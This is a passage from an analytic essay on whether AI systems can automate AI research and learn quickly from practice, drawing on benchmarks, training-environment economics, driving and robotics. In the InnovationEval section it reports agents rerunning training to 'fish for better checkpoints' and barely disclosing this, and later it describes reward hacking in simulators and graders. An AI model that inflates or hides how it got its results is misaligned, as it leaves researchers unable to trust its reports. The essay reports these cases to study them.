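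Both essays use evolution as evidence. Forethought treats the savanna as a narrow training ground that still produced a general learner. Reed says evolution succeeded because it had diverse problems to work with. Our ancestors had to deal with weather, animals and other people, so human learning spread from a physical and social world to abstract symbols. An algorithm from a data centre would have to spread from abstract symbols to the physical and social world, and evolution offers no example of that.

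The objection largely doesn't apply to AI research, because AI laboratories do real AI research that their systems can practise on. AI could therefore automate AI research even if Reed is right about every other occupation.

### How much AI research AI can do

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks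 they gave to agents, so improved ability may not account for all of the increase since March.

These figures measure how often an agent completes a task that a researcher has chosen for it. A research project consists of many such tasks. If an agent has a 46% chance at each of five tasks and can't retry, it completes all five about 2% of the time. The increase is evidence that AI is taking over more of the work in AI research, as the scaling phase requires, but it doesn't show AI finding new ways to learn.

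METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess the company's overall pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

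If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Progress comes from better software as well as more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if compute had been responsible for half of earlier progress, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
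2. Improving software takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labour. To make it two to three times faster, labour has to become four to nine times more productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive.

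Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. However, METR measured the acceleration with an index of benchmark results, the kind of measure Reed distrusts. The public evidence also doesn't show how much of the extra progress came from new learning methods. Some of it could have come from better training data or fixing bugs faster.

InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, looks for a new learning method directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it works:

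1. The researchers chose a recent training technique that the models had never seen. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.
2. They gave each AI agent a strong existing method and asked it to invent a better one. The agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.
3. The agent had to think of ideas, program them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.
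4. The researchers compared its improvement with the improvement from SDPO.

Forethought lists this kind of self-distillation among its promising routes to better sample efficiency, so the test is close to the kind of research the two-step view needs AI to do. Neither model did well. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying existing methods.

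Both agents also reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. This is an example of Goodhart's law in AI research, the job where Reed's objection should apply least. A false proof can't pass a proof checker by luck, which may help explain why AI proved famous conjectures in the same year that it did badly here.

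Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent the technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that they also had difficulty carrying out an idea. Still, InnovationEval has so far used only one technique as its standard, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

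Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different weakness. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, according to R&D World, and criticized weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. They may have graded harshly because they had just answered the same questions themselves, and two papers is a very small sample.

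*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, applies Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much you gain by speeding up the rest. If people still do 30% of the work at their old speed, making the other 70% a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project by only about 3.3 times. For a tenfold gain like Cotra's, people would have to do less than a tenth of the original work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But if agents can do the engineering and still can't design a sound experiment, AI can make research much faster while people still have to find the new learning algorithm.

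## Whether models trained at scale now learn faster from new experience

If today's training methods already produce models that learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, nobody has to discover a new learning algorithm. If the in-context learning that appeared in GPT-3 keeps improving, a model could be very inefficient to train and still learn a new job about as fast as a person. In July 2026, one of the most direct tests of whether models learn quickly from new experience found no sign that they do. By the end of the year, several models had improved substantially with practice on the same test.

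### Three ways to learn after training

In-context learning lasts only as long as the record of what has happened stays in the model's input.

A model can keep a lesson for longer by writing notes and reading them later. The notes preserve only what the model selected and could put into words. Many systems do something similar automatically through *compaction*, which replaces an overlong history with a summary.

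The third way is to change the weights. This can store skills that are hard to describe, and it takes up no room in the input, but it can damage older knowledge. Sutton and Javed think language models most need this kind of learning. Most of the results from 2026 involve the other two ways.

### Replaying Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. Epoch AI chose it for a test called EBR-bench because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and measures how many of 21 objectives the player achieves. The model gets the rulebook and can look up cards and keep notes. It plays the same five days repeatedly, and only its last few playthroughs count towards its score.

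Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started higher.

The models kept making the same basic mistake of losing too many cards to fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round, which allows about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which allows fewer than eight.

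The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and they might achieve twice as much with the best deck as with the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Better notes would have given the models only limited help. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained far below the expert. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

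Newer models may score higher because they know more when they start, so higher scores alone don't show that they learn faster. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that in another card game, Slay the Spire, frontier models went from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within months. That improvement was between generations of models, so it is little evidence of what any one model learned by playing.

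Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a way to separate the two:

1. The model plays ten times, knowing that only the last two playthroughs count. Its score is the better of those two.
2. In a separate run, the model plays only twice and knows it must score as high as possible immediately. Its score is again the better of the two.
3. The *learning score* is the first result minus the second.

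The model's prior knowledge should help it in both runs, so most of that effect cancels out. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Benjamin Ou of Epoch AI then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

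AlphaStar needed far more practice than a professional player, but the best models now learn almost as much as people do from up to ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. This is strong evidence of faster learning, because the people and the models had the same amount of practice.

The human and AI gains are measured slightly differently. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and compared each person's final scores with their own first two playthroughs. The players knew those early playthroughs wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard, which would make their later improvement look larger. Epoch AI read the game records and saw no one waste the early playthroughs. Any such bias would make the models look further behind people than they are.

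A high score can also come from a single insight. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players skip much of the planning the test is meant to measure. Finding the trick was impressive, but a model might find it just by reading the card carefully.

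The test setup also affects scores. When Epoch AI changed only how long the history could get before it was compacted into a summary, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the shorter limit, or nearly three objectives, while Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These effects are as large as most of the learning scores from October. Using the same settings for the long and short runs removes some of the problem, but bad summaries probably do more harm over ten playthroughs than over two.

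Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, thought the setup was holding models back. It found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI chose not to force models to reorganise their notes because it considers good note-keeping part of the skill being tested. It has seen more capable models take better notes and get higher learning scores.

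### Students and agents at the same games

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, August 2026) found much weaker learning. In the study, 32 students and four kinds of self-improving AI agent played Four in a Row, Othello on a small board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls one at a time to trap a cat before it reaches the edge.

Each game has an obvious move that is often bad. A beginner at Othello, for example, flips as many discs as possible and may have few good moves later. Guo and colleagues used programs to evaluate every available move to see whether players were choosing better ones even if they were still losing.

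The students improved within about a dozen games. All 12 who played Four in a Row chose the best move more often by the end, and all nine who played CircleCat got better at closing off escape routes. Their win rates improved much less. The median rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and didn't change in the other two games.

The agents played each game 128 times. They kept written lessons from earlier games, but nobody trained their weights on these games. Their play sometimes improved for a while and then got worse. One agent had a very long strategy text by its fiftieth game of Four in a Row, yet it misjudged where its piece would land, announced a win that hadn't happened, and lost. In CircleCat, the same kind of agent had already written that it should seal gaps shared by several escape routes, but it acted too late and the cat escaped. The agent added to its notes, and in the next game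 the cat escaped in much the same way.

These results show that storing a lesson in words doesn't ensure that a model will use it. They are weaker evidence that the models can't learn, because an agent that miscalculates the results of moves may draw the wrong lesson from a loss or fail to carry out the right one. Giving the agents a program that shows the result of each possible move would help separate failures to learn from failures to calculate. The study came out before Fable 5.2, so it doesn't contradict Ou's later results.

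Guo and colleagues deliberately excluded systems trained on the games themselves, which can become much better than ordinary players. Extensive practice would work well here because all three games take little computing power to simulate. The agents failed to learn quickly from little practice.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are based on François Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The first, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In the newest version, the solver must play a game without instructions.

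The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its games, which take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they assume that players understand things like objects, bouncing and enclosed spaces. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

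For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions / model actions)²,

where the human figure is roughly the median for people who finished the level. The ratio can't exceed 1.15. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, no matter how long the model thinks between them, so the score is close to a direct measure of sample efficiency.

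In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. A model would get that score if it completed only the first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
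| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both by Zvi Mowshowitz, give the November scores for the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

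### What the adapted setup changed

The adapted setup lets a model retain more information than the official one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves.

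OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. The same model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. The weights hadn't changed, so the whole improvement came from the setup. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. The human score is this low because many testers didn't finish every level, and some who did were slow.

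ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reported. It now publishes scores from both the standard setup and an adapted one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at the highest.

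The 37-point gap between its best scores is therefore roughly the difference between learning in context and learning through notes, both of which count as learning from new experience. The standard setup measures how well a model can learn when it has to decide what to remember, and the adapted one is closer to how people use these models.

Mixing the two setups exaggerates progress. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that The Next Web, which published it, made the same mistake in its own coverage. Even on the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

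Some custom setups supply strategies as well as memory. The ARC Prize Foundation found that, on one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a setup that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games, so people had done much of the learning. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the setup.

### Fast learning or familiar puzzles

GPT-6 Astra needed little experience to learn the games. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games, but Astra usually played efficiently once it had worked out the rules. It wrote the rules down in a compact notation of its own, which recorded where objects were and what each control did.

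The run that scored 99.9% also used a lot of compute. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. This fits Knoche's view that a system can learn from less experience if it does more calculation on each piece of it.

Astra may also have started with a lot of relevant practice. The games in the official test are private and differ from the 25 public ones, but developers have known the format since March and could have generated thousands of similar games to train on. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier tests, perhaps by accident. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct number for each colour, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the numbering or the name of the test.

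A model that practises on thousands of games and then learns the next one in a few minutes has still learned something useful. DeepMind's XLand agents did this on a smaller scale. But the ability may fade as tasks become less like games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, says the key question is how robust the skill is, and suspects the model will do best where a program can check its work. ARC Prize says the result doesn't prove AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

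Systems can do well on the older ARC puzzles without large-scale pretraining, which is another reason for caution. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Isaac Liao and Albert Gu used a network with only 76,000 parameters. It started each puzzle with random weights and trained only on that puzzle, yet it solved 20% of a public evaluation set from the first ARC-AGI test. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the first test and 8% on the second after training on many altered copies of a small set of puzzles.

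Both networks can solve only grid puzzles. Their designs suit the task, so they show how much a good starting assumption can help. They also show that a small system can learn from a handful of examples, at least in a narrow field.

Entrants in the ARC competitions have long used systems that learn by changing their weights. In *test-time training*, a system makes altered copies of a new puzzle's examples and trains briefly on them before answering. The method helped entrants reach 53.5% on the first test in 2024. In 2025, the winning entry on the harder second test combined it with synthetic puzzles and scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

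Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, though the contest uses a different private set of games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on compute. A high ARC-AGI-3 score by itself is therefore weak evidence that a system learns quickly in general. It is stronger evidence when the same model can also write software and improve at Earthborne Rangers.

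### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Faster learning, broader prior training and better setups could all have contributed to these results. A developer could separate them as follows:

1. Write a range of new games after the models have finished training, and keep them secret. Some should resemble existing games, and others should have rules that make ordinary gaming instincts misleading.
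2. Test old and new models in both the standard and the adapted setup. If an old model catches up when it gets the better setup, the newer model's advantage came from the setup.
3. Let each model play every game ten times with its notes and history. In a second run, delete both after each playthrough. If the model improves only in the first run, it is learning from experience.
4. Train two copies of a model with the same compute, but leave games and similar practice environments out of one copy's training. If that copy improves much more slowly, the speed of the other depends on familiar practice.
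5. Train models of several sizes by the same method, and count how many playthroughs each needs for the same improvement.

The last step bears most directly on whether compute alone is enough. If larger models need steadily fewer playthroughs, scale itself is improving sample efficiency. If size matters little but a change in training method matters a lot, people had to solve at least part of the problem separately from scaling. The progress between July and November 2026 doesn't show which is true, because newer models may differ in size, training data and method at once.

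Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a week of work, whereas people keep improving at a job for years. Before September, Epoch AI also ran models for 18 playthroughs, but stopped because the extra practice had little effect. Repeating those longer runs with Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, and then extending them to hundreds of playthroughs, would show whether notes are enough for a model to keep improving over a long career or whether its weights eventually have to change.

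## Which tasks can supply experience in bulk

A model can replay Earthborne Rangers hundreds of times because the game runs on a computer and needs no other people. Few jobs meet both conditions. A developer who relies on brute-force experience needs tasks that a system can attempt many times at little cost, with a score that reflects how well it did.

The conditions Irpan saw behind the early successes in games are a useful checklist: almost unlimited experience, self-play, and a clear reward that is hard to cheat. He added that where researchers also have to reward smaller steps, those rewards should come quickly and often. He didn't think any of these conditions was essential, but each makes learning easier.

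A very informative score can partly make up for experience that takes a lot of computing power to produce. One of Irpan's examples was a system that learned to design neural networks and had to train a whole network for every attempt. It needed only about 12,800 attempts, and Irpan thought this was because the score was so informative. A design that raised accuracy from 70% to 71% got a slightly better score, so the system could learn from small improvements.

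### Mathematics and code

Mathematics now meets most of Irpan's conditions. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof existed the next day. Human referees can take months over a long proof, so a system that had to wait for them would get very few scores in a year. It is harder to say how much of the models' skill came from mass practice, because they had also read a great deal of human mathematics.

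Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but the statement may mistranslate the original problem. If the mistake makes the problem trivial, training will reward the trivial proof. Someone therefore has to check each statement, but only once, even if millions of attempts follow.

Code is nearly as convenient. A programmer provides a project with a bug and some failing tests, and the model has to make the tests pass. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the training-environment business in early 2026 and heard about two weaknesses. Solutions that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how well they are designed. A model can also find the answer in a later version of the project if the builder forgets to remove it. One founder told them that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't improve a model's other abilities as much.

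### Office work

Office work usually has no ready-made checker, so an industry has grown up to build them. The pieces are a *training environment*, which is the software the model works in, and a set of tasks to do there. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest roughly this process:

1. Engineers build a replica of a program such as Excel or Slack and fill it with realistic data.
2. Someone who knows the work writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region.
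3. They also write a grader. It may compare the table with a reference answer. For a report or a set of slides, it may be a *rubric*, a marking scheme that another language model applies.
4. They try the task on a model to check that it is neither impossible nor too easy. Several buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.
5. They look for attempts that scored well without doing the work, fix the grader, and try again.

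Experts also write demonstrations for the model to imitate. These are useful when producing good work is easier than writing a program that recognises it. A developer can also use the model's own best attempts as demonstrations.

One replica website can support hundreds of tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these replicas, which it can reuse for later models. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that training on one task costs $480 per run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400.

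| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a product like Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex programming task | $20,000 |
| Compute for one task over five training runs | $2,400 |

Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if developers conclude that buying cheap tasks wastes money. Its estimate also depends heavily on the token price. A developer whose own tokens cost a tenth as much would spend $240.

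Even so, these prices aren't prohibitive. If a model needed 1,000 practice tasks for each of the 20,000 kinds of task in the imaginary economy, at $1,000 apiece, they would cost $20 billion. That is close to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI would spend on compute for research and development in 2026, according to a projection cited by Barber and Denain.

Labour may be a bigger obstacle than money. Reed cites Mechanize's description of one engineer spending a week building an environment to fix one observed failure. If all 20 million practice tasks took that long, they would occupy 400,000 engineers for a year. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. For example, a contractor hired for human expertise may just ask a language model.

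The largest suppliers are growing quickly. Mercor, which supplies expert data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026). It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). In November its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026).

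This spending is evidence against the purest version of the brute-force view. Sutton's argument for methods that exploit computation relies on computation getting cheaper, but most of Mercor's costs are the wages of lawyers, doctors and other specialists. However, developers need to pay for a task only once and can then use it to train every later model.

A good rubric is also hard to write for work that depends on judgement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Research is less repetitive than filing expenses, so the result doesn't rule out good performance on routine office work.

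### Driving

Driving is unusual because the real world has already supplied experience in bulk. At 30 miles an hour, 10,000 years of non-stop driving covers about 2.6 billion miles. Tesla's customers have supervised its software for about 10 billion miles of driving. Each car can collect experience only at normal speed, but many cars can do so at once, and the customers pay for the cars.

A learner who practises for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Tesla's total of about 10 billion miles is about 17 million times as much. Waymo's cars have driven well over 200 million miles without a human driver, more than 300,000 times as much as the learner. If we count the learner's 93,000 waking hours before the first lesson, the ratios fall to about 3,600 for Tesla and 70 for Waymo. Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds 33 million hours at the same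 speed.

These ratios are a poor measure of what the cars needed to learn. Many of the miles were routine trips by systems that could already drive, and the companies have little reason to train on all of them. Driving safely also requires practice with events that rarely happen. If a type of accident occurs once in 100 million miles, Waymo's cars may have encountered it only two or three times. A simulator can stage it thousands of times, with different weather and traffic, but only if its builders know roughly how it unfolds.

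Driving has no clear score either. A crash is an obvious failure, but crashes are rare, and a car can avoid them by not moving. Developers therefore have to reward other things, such as making progress and keeping a safe distance, and decide how much weight to give each.

Self-driving cars may need much of their training data because the small computer in the car limits the size of the network that steers. If so, a better in-car chip could greatly reduce the driving experience needed. Developers can run enormous simulators in a data centre, but that doesn't enlarge the network in the car. A developer could test this explanation by training networks of different sizes in the same simulator and measuring how much practice each needs. If a network a thousand times larger still needed millions of hours, the car's computer would be a poor explanation.

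### Robots

Robot makers don't have millions of customers collecting experience for them. In the earlier example, 5,000 fast simulators produced 10,000 years of practice in about 37 days. To match that, a hundred real robots running nonstop at normal speed would need a century. Ten thousand robots would need a year, provided that they never broke down and someone put the laundry back on the chair after each attempt.

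Developers can also pay people to operate robots by remote control and train a model to imitate them. Patel says that millions of hours of such demonstrations haven't been enough for complex, open-ended work. A million hours is only about 114 years. Collecting 10,000 years of demonstrations would take about 44,000 people working full time for a year, and at $20 an hour their wages would cost about $1.8 billion. A large company could afford that for one very valuable skill, but not for thousands, so brute force in robotics depends heavily on transfer, where training on some skills helps a model learn others.

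Transfer between robots has improved. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that one of its models could adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data, about as long as Patel thinks a person needs. The data gap may now be small for this narrow task, although the model still needs far more prior training on robots.

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

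A humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models also picked metal brackets out of bins at Mercedes-Benz factories and sorted them into the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes the head of the robot's maker as saying the model improved a lot after a few weeks of extra training and did only slightly worse when it moved to the real line. The companies haven't disclosed how many attempts they counted or how fast the robot worked. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a car needs ten, the robot would get the whole set right only about two thirds of the time.

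General language models have become surprisingly good at controlling robots without this kind of specialised training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room and layout. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Fable 5.2 in 43.

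Astra had a perfect record at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Much of the difficulty of the piano and abacus tasks is working out what to do, which language models have had a lot of practice at, whereas loading laundry takes little thought but a lot of dexterity.

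An October comparison had similar results. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It could lift the pot with both hands once someone told it to hold the handles.

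The specialised models may already have lost their lead. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked general language models first and second in late November, after newer versions had come out. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best system succeeded at least four times in five on 17% of tasks in August 2025, 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

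A language model that needs five practice episodes instead of thousands of years of practice is encouraging for robotics. But it supports transfer more than mass practice, because nobody had to generate experience with toy pianos in bulk.

### When the score comes late

*Horizon length* is how long a system must act before it learns whether it did well. Suppose a model is learning to sell software to hospitals, and each sale takes six months to succeed or fail. A hundred rounds of training, each building on the last, would take 50 years. The developer could get more information from each round by attempting thousands of sales at once, though there might not be enough hospitals, and each round would still take six months.

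Training a model to do a month's work often doesn't require an environment that lasts a month. A programmer spends much of a month reading, thinking and typing, and a model on fast chips can do all of that in far less time. But faster chips can't speed up a customer's decision, a harvest or a clinical trial. How well a long task suits brute force therefore depends less on its total length than on how much of it is waiting.

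Long tasks also produce less information for the same amount of compute, because a model usually gets one score per attempt, whether it wrote a thousand tokens or a million. If a long attempt fails, any of hundreds of decisions may have caused the failure.

Unreliable surroundings add to the problem. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) consider an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding a supplier to confirming delivery. If each step works with probability *δ*, the chance that a chain of *k* steps works is at most

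*δ*ᵏ.

If each step works 90% of the time, all six steps work 53% of the time, and that falls to 26% if each step works 80% of the time. An agent that did everything right could still fail because a website listed goods that were out of stock, and training would then discourage a good strategy.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent can't retry. If it can try each step twice, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the whole chain works 94% of the time. But the agent has to notice each failure, which may be difficult when the sign is a parcel that doesn't arrive. Ding and Wang propose making online marketplaces more predictable and easier to verify, so that they can supply real-world training signals. They work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces, but the idea is sensible because a payment or a delivery is harder to fake than a high score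 from another language model.

Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding intermediate steps. OpenAI did this in Dota 2, and a sales model could get credit for arranging a meeting. But the model may then learn to arrange meetings with people who will never buy. Irpan describes a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting checkpoints and collecting power-ups. The system could score more by collecting power-ups indefinitely than by finishing the race.

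Other people's behaviour is also hard to prepare for. Reed plays Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and spends weeks planning his strategy beforehand. By about the fifth minute, he says, the game no longer resembles his plan. He could prepare for a thousand years and still be surprised, unless his practice opponents behaved like his real ones. He expects an AI trained only in a data centre to have the same problem when it tries to run a business.

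### Learned simulators and AI-written tasks

Developers could widen the range of tasks that AI systems practice by having AI build the simulators and write the tasks. Some systems have already learned to play Minecraft inside world models, which are simulators learned from recordings, without playing the real game. Companies also use world models to train self-driving cars. These simulators work best when there are plenty of recordings and the world behaves consistently. A falling cup is easier to simulate than a customer, who may react in a way that nobody has recorded.

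A good simulator sometimes removes the need for training. Irpan compared simulated robots that learned to run in about 6,400 hours of processor time with an older method that planned its movements in nearly real time without training. The older method could try possible movements in an exact physics simulator before choosing one. A developer with an accurate simulator can therefore use compute to train a system in advance or to plan its actions as it goes.

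AI-written tasks are most promising in code and mathematics, where solutions can be checked independently. A model can insert a bug into a working program, and the original tests will show whether another model has fixed it. AI systems can also build replicas of office software much more cheaply than people can. But one researcher at an AI laboratory complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy replica websites people make with AI, which he considered useless for training. If a replica shop accepts an order without payment, a model may learn to skip the payment page.

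Training favours whatever scores well, so it can reinforce behaviour that exploits such errors. Irpan heard from a friend about a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point above a table. The simulator defined the point relative to the table, and nobody had fixed the table to the floor. The arm learned to hit the table so hard that the table fell over, which brought the point within reach. Scores for written work can go wrong in the same way. Researchers at Salesforce trained a model to score highly on an automatic measure of summary quality. It scored higher than any other model they tried, but it wrote disconnected fragments, and they used a different one.

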